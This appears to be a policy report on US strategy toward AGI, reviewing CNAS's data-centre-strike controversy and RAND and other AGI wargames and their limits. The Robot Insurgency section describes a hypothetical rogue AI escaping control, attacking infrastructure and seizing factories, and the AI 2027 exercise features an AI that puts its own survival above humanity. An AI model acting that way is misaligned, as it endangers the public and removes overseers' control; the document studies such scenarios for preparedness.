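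They say Rideout is neither a plan for winning the race nor a way of slowing it. They think the danger is the belief that the winner takes everything, because a government that believes it may take terrible risks to avoid coming second. Rideout would probably fit into the Pentagon's normal work more easily than the other strategies, since the department already buys defences and assesses its own vulnerabilities. But it fails if the first problem on Mitre and Predd's list turns out to be real, because a country can't ride out a weapon that leaves it with nothing to respond with.

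In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) is more concerned with accidents than with war. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on each other, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. AI agents are going into many such systems, and they act faster than people can follow. Jackson therefore expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular part of life. In a 2026 survey he cites, only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

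In his account, countries first sprint to advanced AI and then run a marathon of using it. The country with the largest benefits after subtracting the damage wins the marathon. A late starter could win, as in this example with invented figures. Country A begins using AGI two years before country B. A gains 100 a year but loses 60 to accidents and disruption, while B gains 100 a year and loses only 30. After four years A leads by 160 to 140, but after five B leads by 210 to 200.

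This is a useful correction to the idea that everything depends on finishing first, but the calculation holds only if A doesn't use its two years to cripple B's programme or pull so far ahead that B never catches up. In either case, B's better safety record wouldn't help. Jackson also writes about firms, infrastructure and local government as much as about national policy, so much of what he recommends is outside the Pentagon's control.

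### Did CNAS propose bombing Chinese data centres?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, caused a small uproar in the press. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific programme.

The report is mostly cautious. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument, not as a forecast, that AGI exists or soon will, and asks how that would affect competition between the United States and China. He doubts that building AGI would automatically make either country dominant, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost. He divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. His nine recommendations include talks with China, better tracking of AI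 progress, and programmes to cushion the effects on society.

Two of the nine are more aggressive. Stokes wants the government to run an exercise on "when and how" it might step in to keep China from building AGI. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first.

The press accounts concentrated on what intervention might mean. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes called for readiness drills that extended to strikes on Chinese data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* went further and reported that he had suggested bombing them. By the time the story reached OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, it had become a proposal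 from the whole organisation. (CNAS (2025) takes no institutional positions, and its reports give their authors' views.)

The passages that these accounts quote don't support the word "proposes". Stokes discussed the options open to whichever country was behind, starting with sabotage and cyberattack, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He put attacks with missiles and bombs last and called them "the most dangerous" option. Wilkins and TechRadar also said that the report treats AGI as inevitable, but Stokes says plainly that he makes no judgement about whether it will emerge.

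Still, a headline saying that Stokes wanted the government to consider strikes was fair. At an online event a week after publication, he said that agencies including the Defense Department should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such extreme measures. That assessment is one of the first steps in planning an attack, though proposing it isn't a call to attack.

*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, called such talk indistinguishable from terrorism. It also quoted Stokes's phrase about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had always wanted to influence policy. In context, he was describing how policymakers should learn about AGI, as an earlier generation had learned about nuclear weapons. The reaction is partly propaganda, but it shows a drawback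 of publishing this kind of scenario, which is that people in Beijing also read it and have little reason to believe that someone studying an option doesn't want it.

#### Would intervention work?

RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* had already examined a related doctrine, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which each power threatens to attack the other's AI projects if they get too far ahead. The paper gives several reasons to think MAIM would fail. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to start a war over, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat might even speed up the race, because a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

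These objections apply almost as well to a single attack as to a standing threat. Stokes partly answers the intelligence objection by recommending better tracking of the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. But he also accepts that AGI's emergence may not be sudden or observable, in which case a president would not know when to act, even with good tracking. An attack would also leave China with its researchers and their knowledge, so it would probably delay the programme and give China a strong reason to resume it in secret.

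TechRadar treated recent events in the Middle East as evidence that such attacks are effective. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres there, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The episode shows that data centres are vulnerable, but it is little evidence of whether the United States could stop a national AI programme spread across China, or of what a nuclear-armed China would do afterwards.

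An exercise of the kind Stokes recommends could bring out all these difficulties and might well persuade the players that strikes are a bad idea, which is a good reason to hold one. But the organisers would have to let players consider whether to intervene, as well as "when and how".

### How the assumptions change the advice

The works differ on the four assumptions roughly as follows.

| Work | How fast? | Lasting lead for the first? | Is China the main danger? | Can control be lost? |
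|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitre on the five problems | Uncertain | Possibly | One of several | Yes, one of the five problems |
| *AI 2027* | Within about three years of publication | Yes, because AI speeds up AI research | China drives the race, but the AI is worse | Yes, the central danger |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Plan for any course | Believing in one is itself dangerous | War with any rival is | Secondary to war |
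| Jackson | Benefits build up over years | Not if the leader suffers more damage | A competitor, alongside accidents | Yes, but smaller accidents get more attention |
| CNAS | No forecast | Not automatically | The report is about China | Yes, one of five ways power could shift |

A sensible recommendation can become useless if AGI arrives sooner or later than expected. If AGI is fifteen years away, the Pentagon can put it into an approved planning scenario and let the services debate it. If it is two years away, approving a scenario might take longer than the warning time, and short contingency plans are the only realistic choice. The speed of the transition also affects what rivals do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice American progress and respond, while a sudden jump could catch it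 unawares. A planner who expects the slower transition therefore has more reason to worry about a Chinese attack on American data centres, the danger that Rideout tries to reduce.

The case for racing or intervening is strongest if the first country to build AGI gains a permanent lead. Nuclear weapons make such a lead less likely. IAPS points out that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival noticed. If the lead is temporary, a war to prevent it would do much more harm than good, and the case for Jackson's emphasis on endurance is stronger.

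If China is the main danger, it makes sense to keep it from getting chips and stealing models. Those measures do very little to stop an amateur from using an American model to make a pathogen. Someone worried mainly about amateurs would instead spend money on safeguards in American models, disease surveillance and stocks of medicine, and might want to share some of that work with China.

Loss of control changes the advice most, and two RAND studies have modelled why. In RAND (2025), a country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the benefit of being first against the risk. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

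A much simpler game, with invented numbers, shows the logic. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. If only one races, it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out on average. Each country that races also adds a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which both would lose 1,000, which is an expected loss of 50 each. If both hold back, each gets 0, but a country that races alone can expect to gain 50. If its rival races, a country can expect to lose 100 by racing too, or 150 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each has an expected loss of 100 instead of the 0 they would get by both holding back.

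If the added risk is 15 per cent, each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 150. The payoff from racing alone is then −50. If its rival races, a country gets −300 by racing too and −250 by holding back. Each country does better by holding back even if the other doesn't, so neither needs a treaty. At the lower risk, both would gain from an agreement but each would be tempted to cheat, so it matters whether they can check on each other. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building tools for this, including a fully verifiable data centre, while also extending the American lead and investing in resilience.

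The real risk could be anywhere in that range or well outside it, and reasonable people disagree enormously about it. It also affects Stokes's advice about theft. Stealing China's AGI would be a great success if the system did what its owners wanted, but if its makers were losing control of it without knowing, the theft would bring the same problem to the United States.

Given this much uncertainty, it makes sense to start with measures that help in most of the futures. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recommends planning for several AI futures instead of one, and notes that American choices, such as how tightly to control exports, affect which future arrives. On any of the assumptions above, it is worth finding out what the most capable systems can do, protecting American data centres and deciding who gives orders in an AI emergency. Bombing Chinese data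 centres makes sense only if planners have good evidence that AGI is close, that the lead would last, that China's use of AGI would be intolerable, that the intelligence is right and that the war would stay small.

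## How do the AGI exercises work, and what have they found?

RAND runs two-hour exercises in which a group of officials plays through a crisis based on one of several possible AGI futures. RAND calls these Day After AGI exercises and runs them on a platform named Infinite Potential. By October 2025, its staff had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That works out at an average of about 13 or 14 players per exercise.

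RAND has also built a broader game called Tsunami, and at least two other groups run games about the race to AGI. The games have different rules and kinds of players, so a result that appears in several of them deserves more attention than one from a single scenario.

### RAND's two-hour format

The exercises are based on Predd's argument that the US government will probably make its AGI policy during crises. Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". For each scenario, the designers want to know which issues the players struggle to understand, which capabilities the players wish the government had, and which playbooks they would want ready. A capability might be a team that can analyse an unfamiliar AI model within a day. A playbook lists the steps and responsibilities for a particular kind of crisis.

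Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting of the National Security Council. Each player represents the interests of one post but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and runs the meeting. The crisis normally happens 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today.

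In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news about the crisis. The players ask questions, work out what the crisis means for national security, review courses of action from their fictional staffs, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks how their first advice looks in hindsight.

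RAND's older Day After exercises end with a return to the present. Only some groups in the AGI exercises take that step, so RAND's analysts have to work out much of the to-do list themselves. A notetaker records the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players mention or imply, and the analysts compare the notes from different groups. RAND may therefore report that players wanted something that none of them explicitly asked for.

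RAND deliberately keeps the exercises short and requires no preparation, so busy people are more likely to come and it can repeat a scenario with many groups. But 13 people sharing two hours would have only about nine minutes each, even without briefings. Players can discover in that time that nobody knows who can shut down a fleet of driverless cars, but they can't design a way to do it.

### Robot Insurgency

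RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Predd and colleagues wanted to study AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems together, because an AI system that escaped control would at first have to act through computer networks. Early on, the people dealing with it might well mistake it for an ordinary cyberattack.

#### The first turn

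The exercise opens in late 2025 or early 2026, after a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have military options against suspected states and can also consider shutting down digital systems to contain the damage.

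All four groups discussed who the culprit might be, because the best response depended on the answer:

- If China did it, players regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists did it, players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI did it, players wanted to cooperate with China quickly, so that both countries could lock down their networks before it spread further.

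It would be very difficult to do all of these at once, because a government is unlikely to help American engineers secure its networks while it sees American forces mobilising near Taiwan.

An example with invented numbers shows why players wanted a fast answer as well as a correct one. Suppose they think there is a 60 per cent chance that China is responsible and a 40 per cent chance that a rogue AI is. Mobilising against China causes 10 units of harm if China is responsible and 200 if the AI is. Cooperating with China causes 100 units if China is responsible and 20 if the AI is. The expected harm is 86 from mobilising and 68 from cooperating, so the players should cooperate even though China is more likely to be responsible.

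If they knew the culprit for certain, they would always choose the better response, and the expected harm would fall to 14. Suppose each day of waiting adds 20 to that harm. Waiting two days for a certain answer is worthwhile, because the total is 54, but waiting three days isn't, because the total is 74. A month-long investigation would be useless for this decision, however accurate it was.

Players also suggested steps that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are probably the most useful results of the first turn, because planners can act on them without first deciding how likely a rogue AI is.

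Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses and more disruptive preventive measures. In a real crisis, this pressure would be strongest in the first few days, when the government would also be most likely to blame the wrong party.

Every group also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown. Players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and the government would need cooperation from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and operate those systems. When players tried to list the infrastructure that most needed protection, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

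#### The second turn

A week later in game time, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that mobilised against China gets the same second turn as a group that telephoned Beijing. Players can say they regret their advice, but they don't have to deal with a Chinese government they have just threatened. This is unfortunate, because the danger of picking the wrong response is the most interesting part of the first turn.

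All four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that there might be no effective response, so they focused more on what the government should have built beforehand, such as backup systems for finance, food and health care.

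The agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks that the government needed to coordinate its response, which could have undone most of the other plans. Only one of the four groups noticed this problem, and its players asked for a separate, trusted way to communicate.

Two groups discussed what to ask of the public but could not agree. Some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, as a kind of civil defence. Others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Players also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and experts who could guess at its motives.

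All four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital, and that Washington should set up a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI ahead of time. Some players in every group also argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require more AI, so they wanted a plan for continuing research during the crisis. These goals are hard to reconcile, because if the United States sped up its AI research during a global AI emergency, Beijing might see it as taking advantage of the situation rather than as a partner.

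RAND compiled seven issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks from these discussions. In its summary, RAND prioritizes rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Predd and colleagues don't estimate what any of this would cost.

They do propose a good next step, which is to run the scenario again and give players some of the missing capabilities, such as a way to trace the attack quickly. If groups with that ability still chose badly, the government would have a reason to spend its money on something else.

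#### The players

Predd and colleagues also published a breakdown of the participants. "Principals" here are people who have held senior posts, such as deputy secretary. The analysts came from RAND and other research organisations.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
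| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, and current or former officials filled 17. Eleven of the officials made up the entire fourth group, and the other six were in the first three groups. The third group had 11 analysts, nine of them junior, and one current or former staff member.

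When all four groups agreed, as they did about talking to China, the result is more persuasive because one group consisted entirely of officials and the other three were mostly analysts. When one or two groups raised a point, it matters a good deal whether the officials' group was among them, and RAND usually doesn't say.

The players also include both serving and former officials. RAND invited people from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Most of the serving officials who played were civil servants, but several were military. It isn't clear whether any of them worked on Pentagon plans.

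### RAND's other scenarios

#### Two Moonshots

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. The scenario begins before anything has gone wrong, with US intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

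The players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's announcement, which both depended on technical claims they could not check. The company also had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since it was asking for help. According to Predd and colleagues, players wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI in both countries and to have an established way of dealing with the companies that build it.

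Players also discussed how to help American companies go faster. They often suggested capital investment and looser energy regulations, and some looked for ways to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Giving an AI company classified data would be a remarkable step, but the idea comes up easily when the first briefing is about a Chinese programme with a 12-month deadline.

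Players disagreed most about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected it to were more willing to consider measures that could destabilise relations with China, and to bypass the government's normal procedures to carry them out. Players who worried more about the technology's safety recommended giving up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

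This disagreement is not surprising, because the advice in published AGI strategies follows from the same assumptions. But players still disagreed after sitting in one room with the same briefing, and two hours of discussion seem to have revealed their beliefs without settling which was right. They therefore wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real, which would be well worth having before a crisis.

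#### Cyber Surprise and Viral Uplift

RAND also ran Cyber Surprise six times. It ran Viral Uplift, an exercise about biological weapons, ten times with 119 players in total, who were senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create, causing a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several governments and other groups are racing to get similar weapons. RAND found that advice again depended on a disputed judgement about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats.

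If AI mostly helps trained biologists work faster, the government can concentrate on the fairly small number of people and laboratories with the necessary skills. If AI lets amateurs do the same work, there are far too many people to watch, and restricting the models looks more attractive. Players argued over which approach to take and how much scientific and commercial progress the country should give up for security.

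Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, to detect new diseases before they spread widely. The pandemic in the scenario influenced that choice, but the recommendation is still a good one because better surveillance would also help against natural outbreaks, and it doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will be able to do.

#### Societal Warfare

Societal Warfare had seven runs between June 2025 and April 2026. In the exercise, China wages an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their fears about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

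Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and sabotage quickly enough to respond. They thought conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might be inadequate, and that state and local officials might have to act first without clear communication with Washington. RAND recommends clearer responsibilities, joint work with allies and faster information sharing. It also recommends that the government treat public trust as a matter of national security, including by supporting retraining for workers.

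That last recommendation has weaker support than the others. According to RAND, players found that hostile messages succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI companies. That is plausible, but the players had no real public to observe, and the scenario already included a successful campaign. A survey or an experiment would provide better evidence.

The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. RAND's description mentions no serving officials. Most of these games took place after the Pentagon halted attendance at think-tank events in July 2025, which may have kept some people away. But RAND doesn't give that as a reason, and the halt didn't apply to other departments.

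### Games with more than one side

In RAND's two-hour exercises, every player usually represents the American government. Nobody plays China, an AI company or the AI. Other games have opposing players who can refuse an offer, lie or do something the organisers didn't expect.

#### Tsunami

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a longer game about relations between states. Players act as national leaders who develop AGI and introduce it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The game covers the whole transition to AGI, whereas a Day After exercise covers one or two meetings during a crisis.

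This makes Tsunami better suited to questions about rivalry. Because its players act as leaders of several countries, it can explore whether other countries would help the United States and what they would ask for in return, whereas a Day After exercise can show only that American players would like China's help. The foreign leaders in Tsunami are still played by people guessing how those governments would act. Tsunami's length is also a drawback, because a cabinet-level official is much more likely to have two hours free than a whole day.

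#### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists, according to the AI 2027 website. The exercise starts at the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the system and is running its own copy.

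In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes joining about a dozen people in a conference room for a simulation. One person played the president, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which his character became more capable and better at building its successors.

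Before play began, Adler rolled dice to decide what the AI valued. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity, and he had to pursue its goals as cleverly as he could. He admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. That weakness is unavoidable when a person plays the AI, and it may make the humans' position look better than it would really be.

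The AI's abilities grow at the pace set out in *AI 2027*, whatever the players do to one another. The exercise can therefore be used to explore what people might do if progress were that fast, but not to judge whether it will be. The organisers seem to have changed the starting point since then. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* describes a newer version that begins in January 2028, nine months later than the earlier one, with an AI that only equals the company's best engineers at coding. The change fits the *AI 2027* authors' own finding that AI progress in 2025 was slower than they had predicted.

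#### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is older and has more formal rules. Researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI. *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists five versions of the game, including an online role-play and an educational board game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

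Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, for example the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out all the results together. Teams can keep some of their choices secret even after that.

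A chart called a technology tree shows which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. The top entry is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. If several teams build it in the last turn, each has to roll, and one unsafe system gives the game a bad ending.

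Suppose each team's system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe (an invented figure). The chance of a good ending is then 80 per cent with one team, but about 51 per cent with three. This is a sensible way to represent a race, because each extra competitor adds to the risk for all the others.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several patterns:

- Companies almost always raced each other when their research was public. Governments usually joined in by backing their own companies.
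- Espionage was common, and stolen research sometimes changed the balance between the two sides in the last turn.
- Governments mostly reacted to problems that AI had already caused.
- Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them.
- The side that was behind sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Military conflict never improved the outcome.

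They also found that Taiwan often came up but rarely decided the outcome. This is relevant to the Pentagon, which has put a great deal of effort into games about Taiwan. Computer networks and research may matter more than ships in a race to AGI, or ships may have had little effect because the game has detailed rules for AI research but reduces military power to a single number.

The players knew a lot about AI, but few seem to have been the sort of people who write war plans. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Most of the others were for universities, students, training courses, think tanks and companies. The published breakdown has no category for government groups, and only seven games took place in the United States.

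### Which findings recur?

The finding with the broadest support is that governments depend on AI companies for information. In Two Moonshots, players wanted to check a company's claims, and in Robot Insurgency they wanted to borrow a company's experts. In Intelligence Rising, American companies often acted behind their government's back. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had to rely on what the developer chose to share, and suggested using public funding and procurement to obtain more information. RAND organised the European exercises too, so they aren't fully independent evidence. But the problem appeared in quite different scenarios, and it has an obvious real-world cause, since companies rather than governments build the systems.

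Stronger infrastructure, such as working backups for hospitals, would also help whether the attacker is a rogue AI, a foreign state or an individual hacker. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for it after a cyberattack. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended it for dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks more generally, along with more government expertise in AI.

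Difficulty attributing attacks is another recurring finding, largely because the scenarios made attribution hard. Robot Insurgency leaves the culprit unidentified, and Societal Warfare mixes real grievances with a foreign campaign. Players in RAND's 1995 exercise on attacks against computer networks had much the same difficulty, and that scenario also left the attacker unidentified. These exercises are good evidence that officials who can't identify an attacker will struggle to agree on a response, though they provide little evidence of how often officials will be in that position.

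The findings about speed also need care, because in both exercises the organisers decided how much time the players had. The European players found international negotiations too slow for the crisis, and teams in Intelligence Rising wrote hasty agreements near the end that soon collapsed. No group could negotiate a treaty with only a week between two turns, so their failure to do so is weak evidence of what countries could do if they had two years.

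Results on cooperation with China varied across the exercises. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted it, players in Two Moonshots were divided, and agreements in Intelligence Rising usually failed. Much of the difference comes from the scenarios, because an escaped rogue AI threatens both countries, while a race gives each of them something to win. The rules also affected the results. Nobody in Robot Insurgency could refuse on China's behalf, so the result shows only that American players would ask for help. In Intelligence Rising, people on the Chinese side could refuse or cheat, but teams could also win by gaining power, which gave them a reason to cheat.

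Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge another such effect. They designed the game to have companies race ahead and create problems unless governments take the initiative, so it is unsurprising that governments in the game spend their time reacting. It is more informative that the government teams rarely took the initiative the rules allowed, even though most players knew a lot about AI.

None of the games provides evidence on how likely loss of control is. In Robot Insurgency, RAND decided that the AI had escaped, and in the other two games, dice helped decide whether the AI was safe. What players did afterwards can still be useful to planners who think loss of control is possible, but the games shouldn't change the mind of anyone who thinks it is science fiction.

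### Have officials used the results?

Serving officials, including people from the military, have played RAND's exercises, which is the third of the four steps of influence. No public document shows that the exercise led an office to adopt Robot Insurgency as a planning scenario, write one of its five playbooks or pay for one of its seven capabilities. RAND's reports describe what the government could do next but don't name an agency that has started.

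Some effects of the exercises would leave no trace. For example, a civil servant who played in 2025 might have gone back to the office and asked who could order a data centre to disconnect. Visible changes would be hard to attribute. Several of RAND's recommendations, such as stronger infrastructure and better cyber defence, have had supporters in government for decades, so more Pentagon spending on either wouldn't by itself show that an AGI exercise was the reason.

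Other organisers have had closer contact with officials who could act. In spring 2025, a Canadian think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), held a full-day scenario exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately start to assess and address the most challenging scenarios. The office's role as co-host is stronger evidence of official interest than a list of guests, but it isn't evidence that Canada changed a plan. The exercise also concerns the Pentagon only indirectly.

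On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in Washington on AI-enabled cyberattack, a narrower subject than AGI, for members of the House committees on homeland security and competition with China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group of members played the US government against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Because the players can write requirements into law, any effect should eventually appear in a bill or an amendment.

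The clearest case of official use inside the Pentagon is also about cyber defence. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that on 27 April 2026 the Army brought 14 senior executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, the second in a series. They came from companies that included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Army's Office of the Principal Cyber Advisor hosted the exercise, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private successor to the National Security Commission on AI, helped to design and moderate it.

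The exercise was much more like a seminar than a battle. Each executive suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict, and then officers and officials asked questions, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Participants discussed AI agents that could respond to an intrusion as well as detect it, but reached no definitive answers.

The Army said the exercise was meant to speed up its adoption of such agents. If it now buys more of them, the exercise may have affected which ones or how soon, but the Army had already decided to adopt them. Several of the executives also represented companies that sell AI or cyber defence, so they were unlikely to advise the Army to wait. Running a version of Robot Insurgency in the same building would require an office willing to ask less comfortable questions, such as what the Army would do if its own agents stopped following orders.

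## What can a war game show, and what can it not?

A war game can show what a group overlooked, took for granted or disagreed about when making a decision, but not how likely the crisis was. It is also weak evidence of what another group would do, let alone another government. Most organisers acknowledge this, but people summarising a game for a briefing slide easily turn "all four groups wanted to talk to China" into a prediction.

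### What games are good for

Thomas Schelling, the economist who proposed Proud Prophet, often pointed out that even a clever person cannot list the things that would never occur to them. An analyst who plans alone has this problem because he invents the enemy's moves as well as his own, whereas in a game someone else plays the enemy.

A war game can reveal a useful surprise even if only one group notices it. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups noticed the threat to telecommunications, but a planner can check whether a response plan depends on those networks, and the answer doesn't depend on how many groups raised the point.

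Games also reveal assumptions that people don't know they hold. In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026), who both use games in their research, describe a war game as a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. Players bring professional habits and beliefs that might never come up in an interview. A game might show, for instance, that a team ignores one kind of intelligence, or that people become more aggressive when they decide as a group. Panda and Reddie call the discussion afterwards essential because players explain their reasoning there.

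Disagreement can be just as useful. If officials from two departments discover in a game that each expected the other to contact the AI companies, they can easily settle the matter the following week, which is much better than finding out during a real crisis.

Peter Perla, who wrote a standard textbook on war gaming, stressed that a game is an exercise in human interaction and that no two games can be the same. This is why games produce surprises and why one game is little help in predicting the next.

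### Why a result is not a forecast

A war game can't show how likely a crisis is, because its organisers decide that the crisis happens. Players also tend to act where real officials might wait, because they know that nobody will die and they came to take an active part. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists this bias toward action among the things that designers find hard to control.

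Designers can't check a game about nuclear war or AGI against real cases, because no two countries have fought a nuclear war and no government has yet had to deal with AGI. The designer of an AGI exercise may never learn whether the players' choices were realistic.

Some designers try to get round these limits by running games as experiments. In 2022, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider described how scholars could do this. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say designers must state a hypothesis, hold everything except the factor being tested as constant as they can, include a comparison group and run the game often enough to tell an effect from luck. Most of the self-described analytic games that League and Dawson have reviewed don't meet this standard. RAND's two-hour exercises don't meet it either, though they weren't intended to.

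An experiment at Stanford came much closer. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence and academia and put them into 48 teams. Each team advised the president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The Americans had a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told some teams that the weapon was very accurate and others that it wasn't, and likewise varied how well trained its crew was.

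Neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in training had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. Because the teams were randomly assigned, this is a real finding about the players, and a slightly worrying one, since a weapon's accuracy ought to affect how people want to use it. But even with more than 200 experts, the experiment had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

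### What four groups out of four can prove

If four groups play a scenario and all ask for the same capability, such as a team that can quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, that does not establish that nearly any group of officials would ask for it.

Let *p* be the share of all such groups that would ask for the capability. If the four groups are independent random draws, the chance that all four ask is *p*⁴. A common rule is to reject any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. The lowest value that remains is the fourth root of 0.05, so the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is about 47 per cent. Four out of four is therefore consistent with slightly less than half of all such groups asking for the capability.

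The lower bound rises slowly as the organisers add groups. If ten groups all raise a point, it is 74 per cent, and it takes 29 unanimous groups to get above 90 per cent. If only one of four groups raises the point, the method rules out little, because the lower bound is about 1 per cent and the matching upper bound is about 75 per cent.

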